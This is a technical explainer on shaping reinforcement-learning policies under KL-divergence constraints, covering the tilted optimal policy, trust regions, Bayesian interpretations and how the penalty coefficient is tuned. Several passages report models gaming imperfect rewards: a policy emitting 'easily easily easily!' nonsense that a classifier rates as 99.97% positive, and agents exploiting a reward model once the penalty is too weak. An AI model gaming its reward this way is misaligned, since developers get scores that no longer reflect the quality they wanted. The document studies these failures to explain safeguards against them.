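# Policy shaping under KL-divergence constraints in reinforcement learning

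## What does it mean to shape a policy under a KL constraint?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour so as to collect more of it. Policy shaping under a KL-divergence constraint adds a restriction: the agent's behaviour may move only so far from that of a fixed starting model. Developers use it when they already have a model that behaves tolerably well and have only an imperfect score for whatever they want beyond that. Today the technique is best known from the training of language models, but the mathematics comes from control theory and applies to any agent that picks its actions at random according to known probabilities. (The phrase "policy shaping" also names a different method, which Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013 and which applies human feedback directly to the choice of action instead of converting it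 into reward.)

### Policy, reward, episode, base policy

A language model given the prompt "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue" writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The model's policy is the rule that turns the text so far into these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so the policy also defines a distribution over complete answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set the problem up this way, and most later work on language models has kept its formulation.

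Once the answer is complete, a reward function assigns it a number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose rewards came from a reward model, a second neural network fitted to human rankings of four to nine answers to the same prompt. One prompt, one answer and one reward make up an episode, and the next prompt starts a new one. In a game or a robot-control task, an episode may include thousands of actions with rewards along the way, but the definitions below still apply.

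The base policy, written π0, is the fixed policy from which distance is measured during training. For InstructGPT, it was GPT-3 after supervised training on answers written by human labelers. Reinforcement learning changed a copy of that model, π, while the original stayed frozen. The frozen model was used only for comparison, to compute the probability that it would have given each answer π produced.

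### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π0 is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π0(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. Put differently, one draws outputs from the new policy, takes the logarithm of how much more probable each has become, and averages. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree exactly and positive otherwise.

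Suppose that answers to the sky question come in only two kinds, plain and cheerful, that the base policy gives each half of the time, and that training raises the share of cheerful answers to 90%. Then

KL(π‖π0) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

Exchanging the two policies gives a different number:

KL(π0‖π) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

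KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, and the order of its arguments matters most at the extremes. If the new policy stops giving plain answers altogether, KL(π‖π0) rises only to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas KL(π0‖π) becomes infinite. If the new policy produces, however rarely, a third kind of answer to which the base policy gives probability zero, the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero in its denominator and KL(π‖π0) is infinite. Policy shaping constrains KL(π‖π0), so a policy can drop old behaviour with a modest increase in divergence but can't adopt behaviour that the base policy never produces. Some formulations make this restriction explicit. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which presents a neuroscientific model of planning, requires the new policy to have probability zero wherever the default policy does.

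The divergence is rarely infinite for a language model, because the output layer gives every token some probability. Making a rare output common instead adds a finite divergence that grows with the logarithm of how rare the output was. If the base policy gives a certain answer once in a million tries and the new policy gives it half of the time, the divergence is about 6.2 nats. That is well within what people allow in practice. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to continue passages of fiction cheerfully and let it move 10 nats from its base policy. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the divergence over a whole response adds up token by token. Their continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats comes to about 0.4 nats per token.

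### A price or a budget

There are two ways to put the constraint into the training problem. The penalty form charges for divergence:

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where E is the average over outputs of the new policy (and, for a language model, over prompts) and the penalty coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat. The budget form sets a ceiling K and leaves everything below it free:

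maximise E[r(y)] subject to KL(π‖π0) ≤ K.

If a cheerful answer earns a reward of 1 and a plain one 0, going from 50% to 90% cheerful answers raises the average reward by 0.4 and results in a KL divergence of 0.368 nats from the base policy. With a KL penalty weighted by β, the new policy scores higher than the base policy if β is below about 1.09. As β falls towards zero, the problem becomes ordinary reward maximisation, and as β grows without limit, the optimal policy approaches the base policy.

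The penalty and budget forms are closely tied. Suppose the best policy for some β uses 5 nats. No other policy that uses 5 nats or fewer can earn more reward, because it would then also have a better penalised score. So the same policy solves the budget problem with K = 5. It is the base policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled, as the next section derives. In training, the choice of form matters more than this equivalence suggests, because a fixed β doesn't determine a run's final divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different divergences, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target.

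Notation varies between papers. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) divides the reward by a constant c and subtracts the divergence with a coefficient of 1. Multiplying this objective by c gives the penalty form above, with c in place of β.

### What the constraint is for

The usual argument for a KL constraint is that the reward is imperfect. A reward model is trained on examples, usually outputs of the base policy or a similar one, and it has to extrapolate when it scores text unlike them. Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward is valid. Ouyang and colleagues added theirs to limit overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Jaques and colleagues, who wrote their rewards by hand, partly from the rules of music theory, argued that hand-written rewards often can't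 be fully trusted either.

A reward is also incomplete by design. Developers don't write terms for grammar, staying on topic or still being able to translate French, because the base policy already does these things and they want it to keep doing them. In the fiction experiments, human judges rated style, and the KL term was meant to keep the text coherent. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the KL term, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. The model answered quite different passages with the same string of nonsense, which ended in "easily easily easily!" and which the classifier scored as 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness, which some algorithms use to keep a policy varied, produced a different kind of gibberish with the same score.

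An accident in the same project showed that a KL penalty can keep a model fluent without making it behave well. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty in a way that trained the model to produce what the judges liked least while still keeping it close to natural language. The model ended up writing fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

It is less clear how well the constraint preserves a model's other abilities. Even with the penalty, the first InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in further training on the pretraining text. One plausible reason for the losses is that the penalty averages over the training prompts, so it doesn't directly penalise changes in behaviour on other inputs. However, Lambert, in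 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports a 2026 study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which divergence measured only on the new task closely predicted how much a model forgot of its old ones (R² = 0.96). They measured KL(π0‖π), the opposite order to the usual penalty. Their result suggests that drift on the training prompts and drift elsewhere tend to go together, but a correlation across training runs doesn't show that a cap on divergence would have prevented the forgetting.

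The remaining reason is stability. Ziegler and colleagues note that the KL term rewards some randomness in the policy, which helps keep it from settling too early on a single kind of output. But most of what practitioners mean by stable training comes from a separate limit, which is also often expressed as a KL divergence and easily mistaken for the one described so far.

### Base policy and trust region

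Reinforcement learning improves a policy in many small updates. Before each update, the algorithm collects samples from the current policy and uses them to estimate which changes would raise the reward. These estimates are reliable only for policies similar to the one that produced the samples, so a large update may produce a policy that performs much worse than predicted. A trust region limits the size of each update.

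Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that the true performance of a new policy is at least its estimated performance minus a constant times the largest KL divergence, over all situations, between the old policy and the new. Raising that lower bound at every update guarantees that performance never falls. The constant from the theory would have made the steps tiny, so their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead limits the average of KL(π_old‖π_new), where π_old is the policy just before the update. The arguments are in the opposite order from those in the penalty on distance from π0.

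Its successor PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, usually has no explicit KL term. Instead, it removes any incentive to push the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities outside a band, for example from 0.8 to 1.2. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. Clipping the ratio at that band averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74, and training with no limit averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy.

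After every update, however, the new policy becomes the old one, and the trust region moves with it. In the example of the two kinds of answers, suppose a trust region allows 0.05 nats per update. A policy can then go from 50% cheerful to 60, 70, 80 and 90% in four permitted steps. The steps add up to 0.12 nats, yet the final policy is 0.37 nats from where it began, and nothing in the rule prevents a fifth step. A trust region limits how far a policy moves in each update, but not how far it moves in total. A limit measured from π0 discourages or forbids distant policies, but a single bad update within the allowed range can still do damage. Many systems use both. Ziegler and colleagues trained with PPO, which restrained each update, and subtracted from the reward a penalty for distance from the frozen model.

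The two limits are easy to confuse because they share their mathematics and sometimes their symbols. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that PPO's clipping produces exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty between successive policies, with a coefficient that varies from sample to sample, so PPO without an explicit KL term still has an implicit one. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) uses the customary π_old for the policy before the update, whereas *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) uses nearly the same symbol for the pretrained model. When a paper reports that it dropped "the KL penalty", readers can tell which limit it means by checking which policy was the second argument of the divergence.

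### Where the idea came from

The objective predates today's language models. *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (Kappen, 2005) studies how to steer a system subject to random noise, with a penalty that grows with the square of the steering force. The paper does not mention KL divergence, but it assumes that control is penalized less in directions where the noise is stronger, and under that assumption the penalty is proportional to the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered motion. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2007) uses the divergence explicitly. Its controller chooses the probabilities of the system's next states directly and is penalized for their KL divergence from the passive dynamics, which describe how the system behaves without control. This penalty was attractive at the time because it simplifies computation, turning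 a hard nonlinear equation for the best policy into a linear one.

Jaques and colleagues replaced the passive dynamics with a trained model. They froze a copy of a neural network that had learned to write melodies from data, then trained another network to follow rules of music theory while staying close to the frozen copy. They contrasted this approach with some earlier KL methods, which measured divergence from the previous iteration's policy, much as a trust region does. Their aim was to retain what the network had learned from data. Ziegler and colleagues cited them for the constraint, applied it to the language model GPT-2, and replaced the hand-written rules with a reward learned from human comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used the same method on GPT-3 across a broad range of instructions.

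Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, says that research on language models largely rediscovered the results of control theory independently. That seems too strong for the constraint itself, since Jaques and colleagues cite both Kappen and Todorov, and Ziegler and colleagues cite Jaques and colleagues. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, most implementations of training from human feedback include a KL penalty towards a reference policy.

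## Which policy is optimal for a given penalty or budget?

The penalty form of the problem has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and let q be any candidate policy, meaning any assignment of probabilities to the possible answers. Its penalised score is

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q‖π0),

where E_q is the average over answers drawn from q. The policy with the highest score is the tilted policy,

π\*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

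Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

### Deriving the tilted policy

Start by writing both terms of the score as one average over q:

J(q) = Σ q(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( q(y)/π0(y) ) ].

Next, take out a factor of −β and move the reward inside the logarithm, since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β):

J(q) = −β · Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / [π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] ).

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the products in the square brackets don't sum to one. They sum to Z, and each of them equals Z · π\*(y). Substituting this and separating the constant gives

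J(q) = β · [ log Z − KL(q‖π\*) ].

The candidate q now appears only in KL(q‖π\*), since Z depends only on the base policy, the reward and β. The score therefore rises only when this KL divergence shrinks. The divergence is zero when q equals the tilted policy π\* and positive otherwise, so the tilted policy reaches the highest possible score, β log Z, and every other policy scores strictly less.

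That property of KL divergence follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = π\*(y)/q(y) and averaging over q turns the left side into −KL(q‖π\*), and the right side is at most zero because the probabilities in π\* sum to one. Dymetman shows that this is enough to prove the result, without calculus or Lagrange multipliers. The one condition is that Z is finite, which holds whenever the number of possible answers is finite or the reward has an upper limit.

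*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives the identity for every q, which is more useful than a formula for the optimum alone. If a neural network cannot represent the tilted policy exactly, the identity shows that the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(q‖π\*). The identity can also be used to calculate this divergence from a policy's shortfall in score. For example, a policy that scores 0.1 below the maximum at β = 0.5 has a KL divergence of exactly 0.2 nats from the tilted policy.

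Small errors in the estimated reward cause only a small shortfall by this measure. If a learner tilts the base policy by a slightly wrong estimate of the reward, its shortfall is β times the divergence between two nearby tilted policies. This is roughly the variance of the error divided by 2β, so halving the error cuts the shortfall to a quarter. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, used this quadratic dependence to prove that a learner estimating the reward as it goes can limit its total shortfall over T rounds to the order of log T. Earlier analyses discarded the KL term and gave a bound that grows with √T.

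Tan and Hong (2025) stress in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the exponential form comes from the objective, not from any particular training algorithm. Two developers who use different algorithms with the same base policy, reward and β are therefore aiming at the same policy, though they may not reach it.

### Reading the formula

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

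π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)] · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β ).

So a reward difference of β between two answers multiplies the odds between them by e, or about 2.7. Only differences in reward matter, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the policy unchanged. Multiplying all rewards by 2 has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Two answers with equal rewards keep exactly their original odds, which is how the tilted policy preserves whatever the reward doesn't measure.

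Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging gives β · log(π\*(y)/π0(y)) = r(y) − β log Z. The two policies therefore determine the rewards up to a constant for each prompt, and direct preference optimization relies on this.

Consider a prompt with three possible answers. The base policy gives a poor answer 90% of the time, a decent one 9% and an excellent one 1%, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the three products are 0.90, 0.09 · e = 0.245 and 0.01 · e² = 0.074. They sum to Z = 1.219, and dividing by this sum gives probabilities of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. The same calculation for smaller β gives the other rows:

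| β | Poor (reward 0) | Decent (reward 1) | Excellent (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from base, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.94 | 4.22 |

At β = 1, the tilted policy still gives the poor answer about three times in four, although a better answer is available and correctly receives a higher reward. Always giving the excellent answer would earn a reward of 2, but its divergence from the base policy is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, so it would score −2.61. The base policy scores 0.11 and the tilted policy 0.20. At β = 0.2, the penalty for the same divergence is only 0.92, and always giving the excellent answer scores 1.08, just below the optimum of 1.09.

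### From penalty to budget

In the table, a smaller β goes with a larger divergence. To see that this always holds, write λ = 1/β for the strength of the tilt. A slight increase in λ changes the probability of each answer at the rate

dπ(y)/dλ = π(y) · ( r(y) − E[r] ),

where E[r] is the current average reward. Answers that beat the average become more common and the rest become rarer. This explains the decent answer in the table, whose probability rises at first and then falls. It gains while the average reward is below 1, peaks at 0.32 when β is about 0.44, and then loses ground to the excellent answer.

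Multiplying this rate by r(y) and summing over answers shows that the average reward rises at the rate Var(r), the variance of the reward under the current tilted policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) obtains the same result by differentiating log Z twice, since the first derivative is the average reward and the second is Var(r).

The formula for the tilted policy gives log(π\*/π0) = λr − log Z, so KL(π\*‖π0) = λE[r] − log Z. Differentiating the divergence with respect to λ gives E[r] + λVar(r) − E[r] = λVar(r), which *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) also proves. Since a variance can't be negative, the divergence never falls as the tilt strengthens. If the rewards differ among the answers that the base policy can give, the divergence strictly rises, and each value of β gives a different K.

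Dividing the rate at which average reward changes by the rate at which KL divergence changes gives 1/λ = β, so along the family of tilted policies, average reward rises by β for each additional nat. In the table, reward rises by 0.51 for 0.79 nats between β = 1 and β = 0.5, or 0.64 per nat, and by 1.10 for 3.30 nats between β = 0.5 and β = 0.2, or 0.33 per nat. Each figure lies between the values of β at the two ends. The optimal policy therefore moves away from the base policy until the next nat would add no more reward than the penalty for it, and each further nat adds less reward than the one before.

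As the previous section argued, if the tilted policy for some β uses exactly K nats, it is also the best policy for a budget of K. The identity adds how much less any other policy q within the budget must earn:

E_q[r] = J(q) + β · KL(q‖π0) ≤ β log Z − β · KL(q‖π\*) + βK = E_π\*[r] − β · KL(q‖π\*).

The tilted policy is therefore the only one that achieves the maximum reward. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. As a corollary, they show that a policy that stays within the budget and falls short of the best reward by ε is at most ε/β nats from the tilted policy. In the example with a budget of 0.92 nats, a policy that stays within the budget and has an average reward of 0.78 instead of 0.83 is within about 0.1 nats of the policy in the β = 0.5 row, however it was trained.

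The match between β and K fails in two cases. If all answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy is the base policy for every β, and a larger budget does not increase the reward. The budget can also exceed the divergence of every tilted policy. In the example, that divergence never exceeds 4.61 nats, the amount needed to give only the excellent answer, so a budget of 10 nats does not limit the optimal policy.

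With many prompts, it also matters whether the budget applies to each prompt or to their average. An average budget has a single β, and the optimal policy diverges most on the prompts where doing so gains the most reward. At β = 0.5, the prompt in the example uses 0.92 nats, a prompt whose answers all score the same uses none, and the average over the two is 0.46. A separate budget for each prompt, as Yang and colleagues define theirs, needs a different β for each prompt. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same mathematics to a different problem, in which the tilt distorts a model of the environment within a KL budget. That budget applies separately to each state-action pair, so each pair has its own tilt strength. Language-model training usually has one β for all prompts, so even an optimal policy can be far from the base policy on some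 prompts while its average divergence is small.

### The tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for the tilted policy has the same shape as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of some evidence and then rescales the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilted policy as the posterior. Training is then variational inference, a standard technique that looks for the closest match to a posterior within a family of distributions that a computer can handle. Here the family is the set of policies that the network can represent, and closeness is measured by the KL(q‖π\*) from the identity.

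*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds a yes-or-no variable whose probability of "yes" rises exponentially with reward, and a "yes" can serve as the evidence. In the example, this is like a judge who reads an answer from the base policy and accepts it with probability exp((r − 2)/β), where 2 is the highest reward. At β = 1, the judge accepts poor answers 14% of the time, decent ones 37% and excellent ones always. About one answer in six passes, and 6% of those that pass are excellent, as in the table. At β = 0.2, only about one answer in 94 passes, but 94% of the accepted answers are excellent. The accepted answers follow the tilted policy, so anyone with enough samples from the base policy could draw from the tilted one without training a model.

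Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that the KL penalty matters more than reward maximisation, because the penalty makes the problem one of matching a whole distribution. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring sequence, or shares it among several that tie. They call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. A language model that always produced the single best text would still be a bad language model. They also note that maximising reward without the KL penalty leads to degeneration, whereas a related method that minimises a different divergence from the target, and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as KL-regularised training.

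They also argue for choosing the target distribution separately from the method of approximating it, two decisions that a training run usually mixes together. If a dialogue system must never swear, for example, the target can be defined as the base policy with all texts containing swear words removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. One can then sample from the base policy and discard texts that contain swear words, or train a network to approximate the target. A bad result may come from the wrong target or from a poor approximation, and the remedies are different.

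The separation is useful, but the Bayesian vocabulary can make the target seem better justified than it is. The developer sets the strength of the evidence by choosing β, whereas in ordinary inference it comes from a model of how the data arose. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 changes the tilt from exp(r) to exp(2r), which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice. The same thing happens if a developer trains to the optimum at β = 1, adopts the result as the new base policy, and repeats the training with the same reward. The final policy is the β = 0.5 row of the table, although both runs used β = 1. If the reward is wrong, the posterior is a correct update on bad evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives little guidance on settings such as β.

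They also list a finding that their account does not explain. Bai and colleagues observed that reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The rates derived above explain part of this. Near the base policy, the reward gained is about λ · Var(r) and the divergence is about λ² · Var(r)/2, so the gain is close to √(2 · Var(r) · KL). However, this relation is a property of tilted policies, and a policy partway through training need not be tilted.

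### Many decisions in a row

So far an answer has been a single choice, but most episodes consist of many. Let s_t be the situation at step t (for a language model, the text so far) and a_t the action taken there. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for what happens after each one. Both policies face the same environment, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio, leaving

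KL(trajectories) = E_π[ Σ_t KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π0(·|s_t) ) ].

By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* to connect penalties on single actions with penalties on whole trajectories. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) adds that the two agree only if later steps are not discounted. Many reinforcement learning methods discount the future, and a discounted penalty gives late deviations less weight than early ones.

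A small average divergence per token can allow a large change at one point in a response. Ten nats over a response of 1,000 tokens is only 0.01 nats per token, but if the divergence all occurs at a single point, it is enough for the policy to always make a choice that the base policy makes once in 22,000 times. A divergence figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response, and how long the responses are.

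To find the optimal policy at each step, work backwards from the end. At the last step, H, nothing follows, so the problem is the single choice solved above. At the step before it, an action brings an immediate reward and leads to a new situation, from which the agent can achieve some best penalised score. Adding the two gives one number for each action, and the problem is again a single choice with that number in place of the reward. Repeating the argument back to the first step gives the regularised Bellman recursion. Set V\*_{H+1} = 0 and compute, for t = H, H−1, …, 1,

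Q\*_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + E[ V\*_{t+1}(s′) ],

V\*_t(s) = β · log Σ_a π0(a|s) · exp( Q\*_t(s,a)/β ),

π\*_t(a|s) = π0(a|s) · exp( (Q\*_t(s,a) − V\*_t(s))/β ).

Here s′ is the next situation, and the average in the first line is over the environment's possible responses. The regularised action value Q\* is an action's immediate reward plus the best penalised score obtainable afterwards. V\* is the single-choice maximum β log Z, with Q\* as the reward. The optimal policy at every step is the base policy tilted by Q\*. Zhao and colleagues derive the recursion by applying the single-choice result at each step.

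Suppose a model can open an answer cautiously or boldly, and the base policy does each half of the time. A cautious opening always leads to a reward of 1. After a bold opening, the base policy finishes well half of the time, for a reward of 2, and badly the other half, for a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the value of the cautious opening is 1, and the value of the bold one is 0.5 · log(0.5 · e⁴ + 0.5 · e⁰) = 1.66, because the model can make the good ending more likely after opening boldly. The optimal policy therefore opens boldly 79% of the time, and then finishes well 98% of the time.

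Some earlier methods steered the base policy with the ordinary action value, the average reward that the base policy would go on to earn. Both openings have an ordinary value of 1, so such a method leaves the opening at 50:50. Even if it then chose the ending optimally, its penalised score would be 1.33, against a possible 1.43. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such methods can fail to maximise the reward or can move further from the base policy than necessary. Its method estimates Q\* with a small separate network and uses the estimate to adjust the base model's token probabilities during generation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reached higher accuracy than the earlier methods with a lower divergence.

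### Why randomness in the environment matters

There seem to be two ways to apply the tilted policy to a sequence. One is to tilt each step by Q\*, as in the recursion. The other is to treat the whole trajectory as a single output, and multiply its base probability by exp(total reward/β). For text they give the same policy. The next situation is simply the current text with the chosen token added, so the average in the first line of the recursion has only one term, and Q\*_t = r_t + V\*_{t+1}. Multiplying the step policies together then adds up the exponents

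(r_1 + V\*_2 − V\*_1) + (r_2 + V\*_3 − V\*_2) + … + (r_H − V\*_H).

The intermediate V\* terms cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the total reward minus V\*_1, where V\*_1 is β log Z for the whole response. In the example of the two openings, tilting the three complete answers directly gives the same probabilities as the recursion, with 0.21 for the cautious answer, 0.78 for the bold one that ends well and 0.01 for the bold one that ends badly.

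Zhou and colleagues use the fact that, because of this cancellation, Q\* in a deterministic environment is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(future reward/β) over continuations sampled from the base policy. They can therefore train their network on ordinary samples of these continuations, without working backwards through the recursion. Once the network has learned the distribution of future rewards under the base policy, it works for any β.

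The two approaches give different results if the environment is random. Suppose the openings and rewards are the same, but a coin toss outside the agent's control decides how a bold opening ends. Tilting whole trajectories still produces a distribution in which bold openings end well 98% of the time. No policy can achieve this, because the agent's actions don't affect the coin toss. In the recursion, the value of the bold opening is now its plain average of 1, the same as for the cautious one, so the optimal policy stays at 50:50.

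Copying only the action probabilities from the tilted trajectories doesn't fix the problem. An agent that did so would open boldly 79% of the time and incur a divergence penalty without earning any more reward. If the bad ending had a reward of −10 instead of 0, the bold opening would average −4, yet 79% of the tilted trajectories would still begin with it. The exponential makes the bad ending's weight almost zero either way, so it hardly matters how bad that ending is. With the same −10 ending, an agent using the recursion, which averages over the coin before tilting, would choose the bold opening about once in 22,000 times.

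Levine traces this risk-seeking behaviour to a hidden assumption that the agent can change the environment's probabilities as well as its own policy, subject to a penalty. The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and optimise only the policy, which gives the recursion again. Bhole and colleagues make the assumption explicit by giving the policy and the environment separate penalty coefficients. When both can change and the two coefficients are equal, tilting whole trajectories gives the optimal solution. In a deterministic environment, any change to the transition probabilities would have infinite divergence, so optimising both has the same solution as optimising the policy alone.

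The order of the arguments in the divergence matters as well. Bhole and colleagues treat the tilted trajectories as a target that the agent can't fully match and ask which policy comes closest. Minimising KL(policy's trajectories‖target) gives the policy from the recursion, while minimising KL(target‖policy's trajectories) gives the risk-seeking policy.

The model doesn't control the prompt either. Tilting prompts and answers together would shift probability towards prompts that are easy to score well on, so the formula for language models has a separate Z for each prompt. Tools can add randomness in the middle of an episode. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that generation with a tool remains deterministic as long as the tool itself adds no randomness. A calculator adds none, but a live web search or a reply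 from a human user generally does. For an agent that depends on search results or user replies, the optimal policy is the one from the recursion, with an average over what the tool or user might return.

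## How is the penalty imposed, and how is its strength chosen?

The tilted policy is the best one for a given β or K, but a developer still has to choose that value, and training has to produce the policy. Schemes for doing this differ in what the developer sets beforehand and what changes during training.

### A fixed coefficient

The simplest scheme sets β once and leaves it alone. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward of each sampled answer:

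R(y) = r(y) − β · log( π(y)/π0(y) ).

The penalised score is the average of this quantity over the policy's own samples. Before training, they rescaled the reward model so that its scores for the base policy's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1, which makes β easier to interpret. They used β = 0.1 for summarising news articles, so each nat of KL divergence lowers the penalised score by a tenth of a standard deviation of reward. For summarising Reddit posts, they used 0.03.

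The resulting divergence can be very sensitive to β. Suppose the base policy uses a trick in one answer in a million, and the trick raises the reward from 0 to 1. Tilting multiplies the odds of the trick by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses the trick in 2% of answers, for a divergence of 0.2 nats. Halving β to 0.05 raises the share to 99.8% and the divergence to 13.8 nats.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, report much the same difficulty. They trained a language model to play a teacher who earns reward when a simulated student's replies sound positive. With a constant penalty per token, the reward outweighed the penalty as soon as the agent found a good enough strategy. Any coefficient high enough to prevent this also kept the agent from learning anything.

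A larger β does not always make training steadier. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO, scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt and includes a KL penalty in its objective. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared GRPO's original default of β = 0.04 with 0.001. At 0.04, the responses suddenly grew long and often nonsensical for about 200 steps before returning to normal. The resulting model scored 0.7 to 2.4 points worse on three of four measures and slightly better on the fourth. One comparison with differences this small can't show which value is better in general, but it is evidence that the penalty doesn't guarantee stability.

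### A controller that adjusts β

Ziegler and colleagues dealt with runs that ended at different divergences by setting a target K and letting β vary. At each step t they measured the current divergence and applied the rule

e_t = clip( (KL(π_t‖π0) − K)/K, −0.2, 0.2 ),

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t),

where "clip" replaces anything outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2 with the nearer end. With a target of 10 nats, a policy at 10.5 nats has an error of 0.05, so β rises by 0.5%. At 12 nats or more, β rises by 2%, the most that the rule allows. Below the target, β falls in the same way. At 2% a step it takes about 35 steps to double, which is quick in a run of some 1,950 batches. For vividly descriptive continuations, they set the target at 6 nats instead of the 10 they allowed for cheerful ones.

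The controller keeps raising β while the divergence is above the target. If the policy responds slowly, β will be too high by the time the divergence reaches the target, and the divergence will then fall below it. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, mentions later work by Stooke and colleagues that used full PID controllers, which also respond to the accumulated error and to how fast the error is changing. He traces the idea of adjusting the coefficient to a variant of PPO that doubled or halved it around a target, although PPO's penalty was on the distance from the previous policy.

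The rule also pushes the divergence up toward K, whereas a constraint only requires it not to exceed K. Training starts at the base policy, where the divergence is zero, so β falls by 2% a step until the divergence reaches 80% of the target. In the earlier example with a poor, a decent and an excellent answer, no tilted policy is more than 4.61 nats from the base policy, so a controller with a target of 10 nats would keep cutting β until the penalty was effectively zero.

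A policy can reach the target divergence and still earn less reward than the best policy at that divergence. For one reward, a sentiment classifier, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the base policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million episodes, the length of their main runs, the trained policies earned clearly less than the optimum at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

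According to Lambert, practitioners have since returned to a small constant β or dropped the penalty. A rewrite of TRL, a widely used training library, removed its adaptive controller, and the open-instruct code that Lambert cites as a current example uses a constant β of 0.05.

### A budget built into the policy

After giving up on a constant penalty, Cohen and colleagues designed a policy that enforces a budget by construction. The developer sets K for the whole episode, in their case 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. Before each token, the network produces a proposed distribution a, by adding corrections to the base policy's scores, and one extra number between 0 and 1. The extra number is the fraction of the remaining budget to spend on this token. The program then mixes the proposal with the base policy,

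π = α · a + (1 − α) · π0,

and searches for the α at which KL(π‖π0) equals the amount to spend. If even the unmixed proposal diverges by less than that, α is 1.

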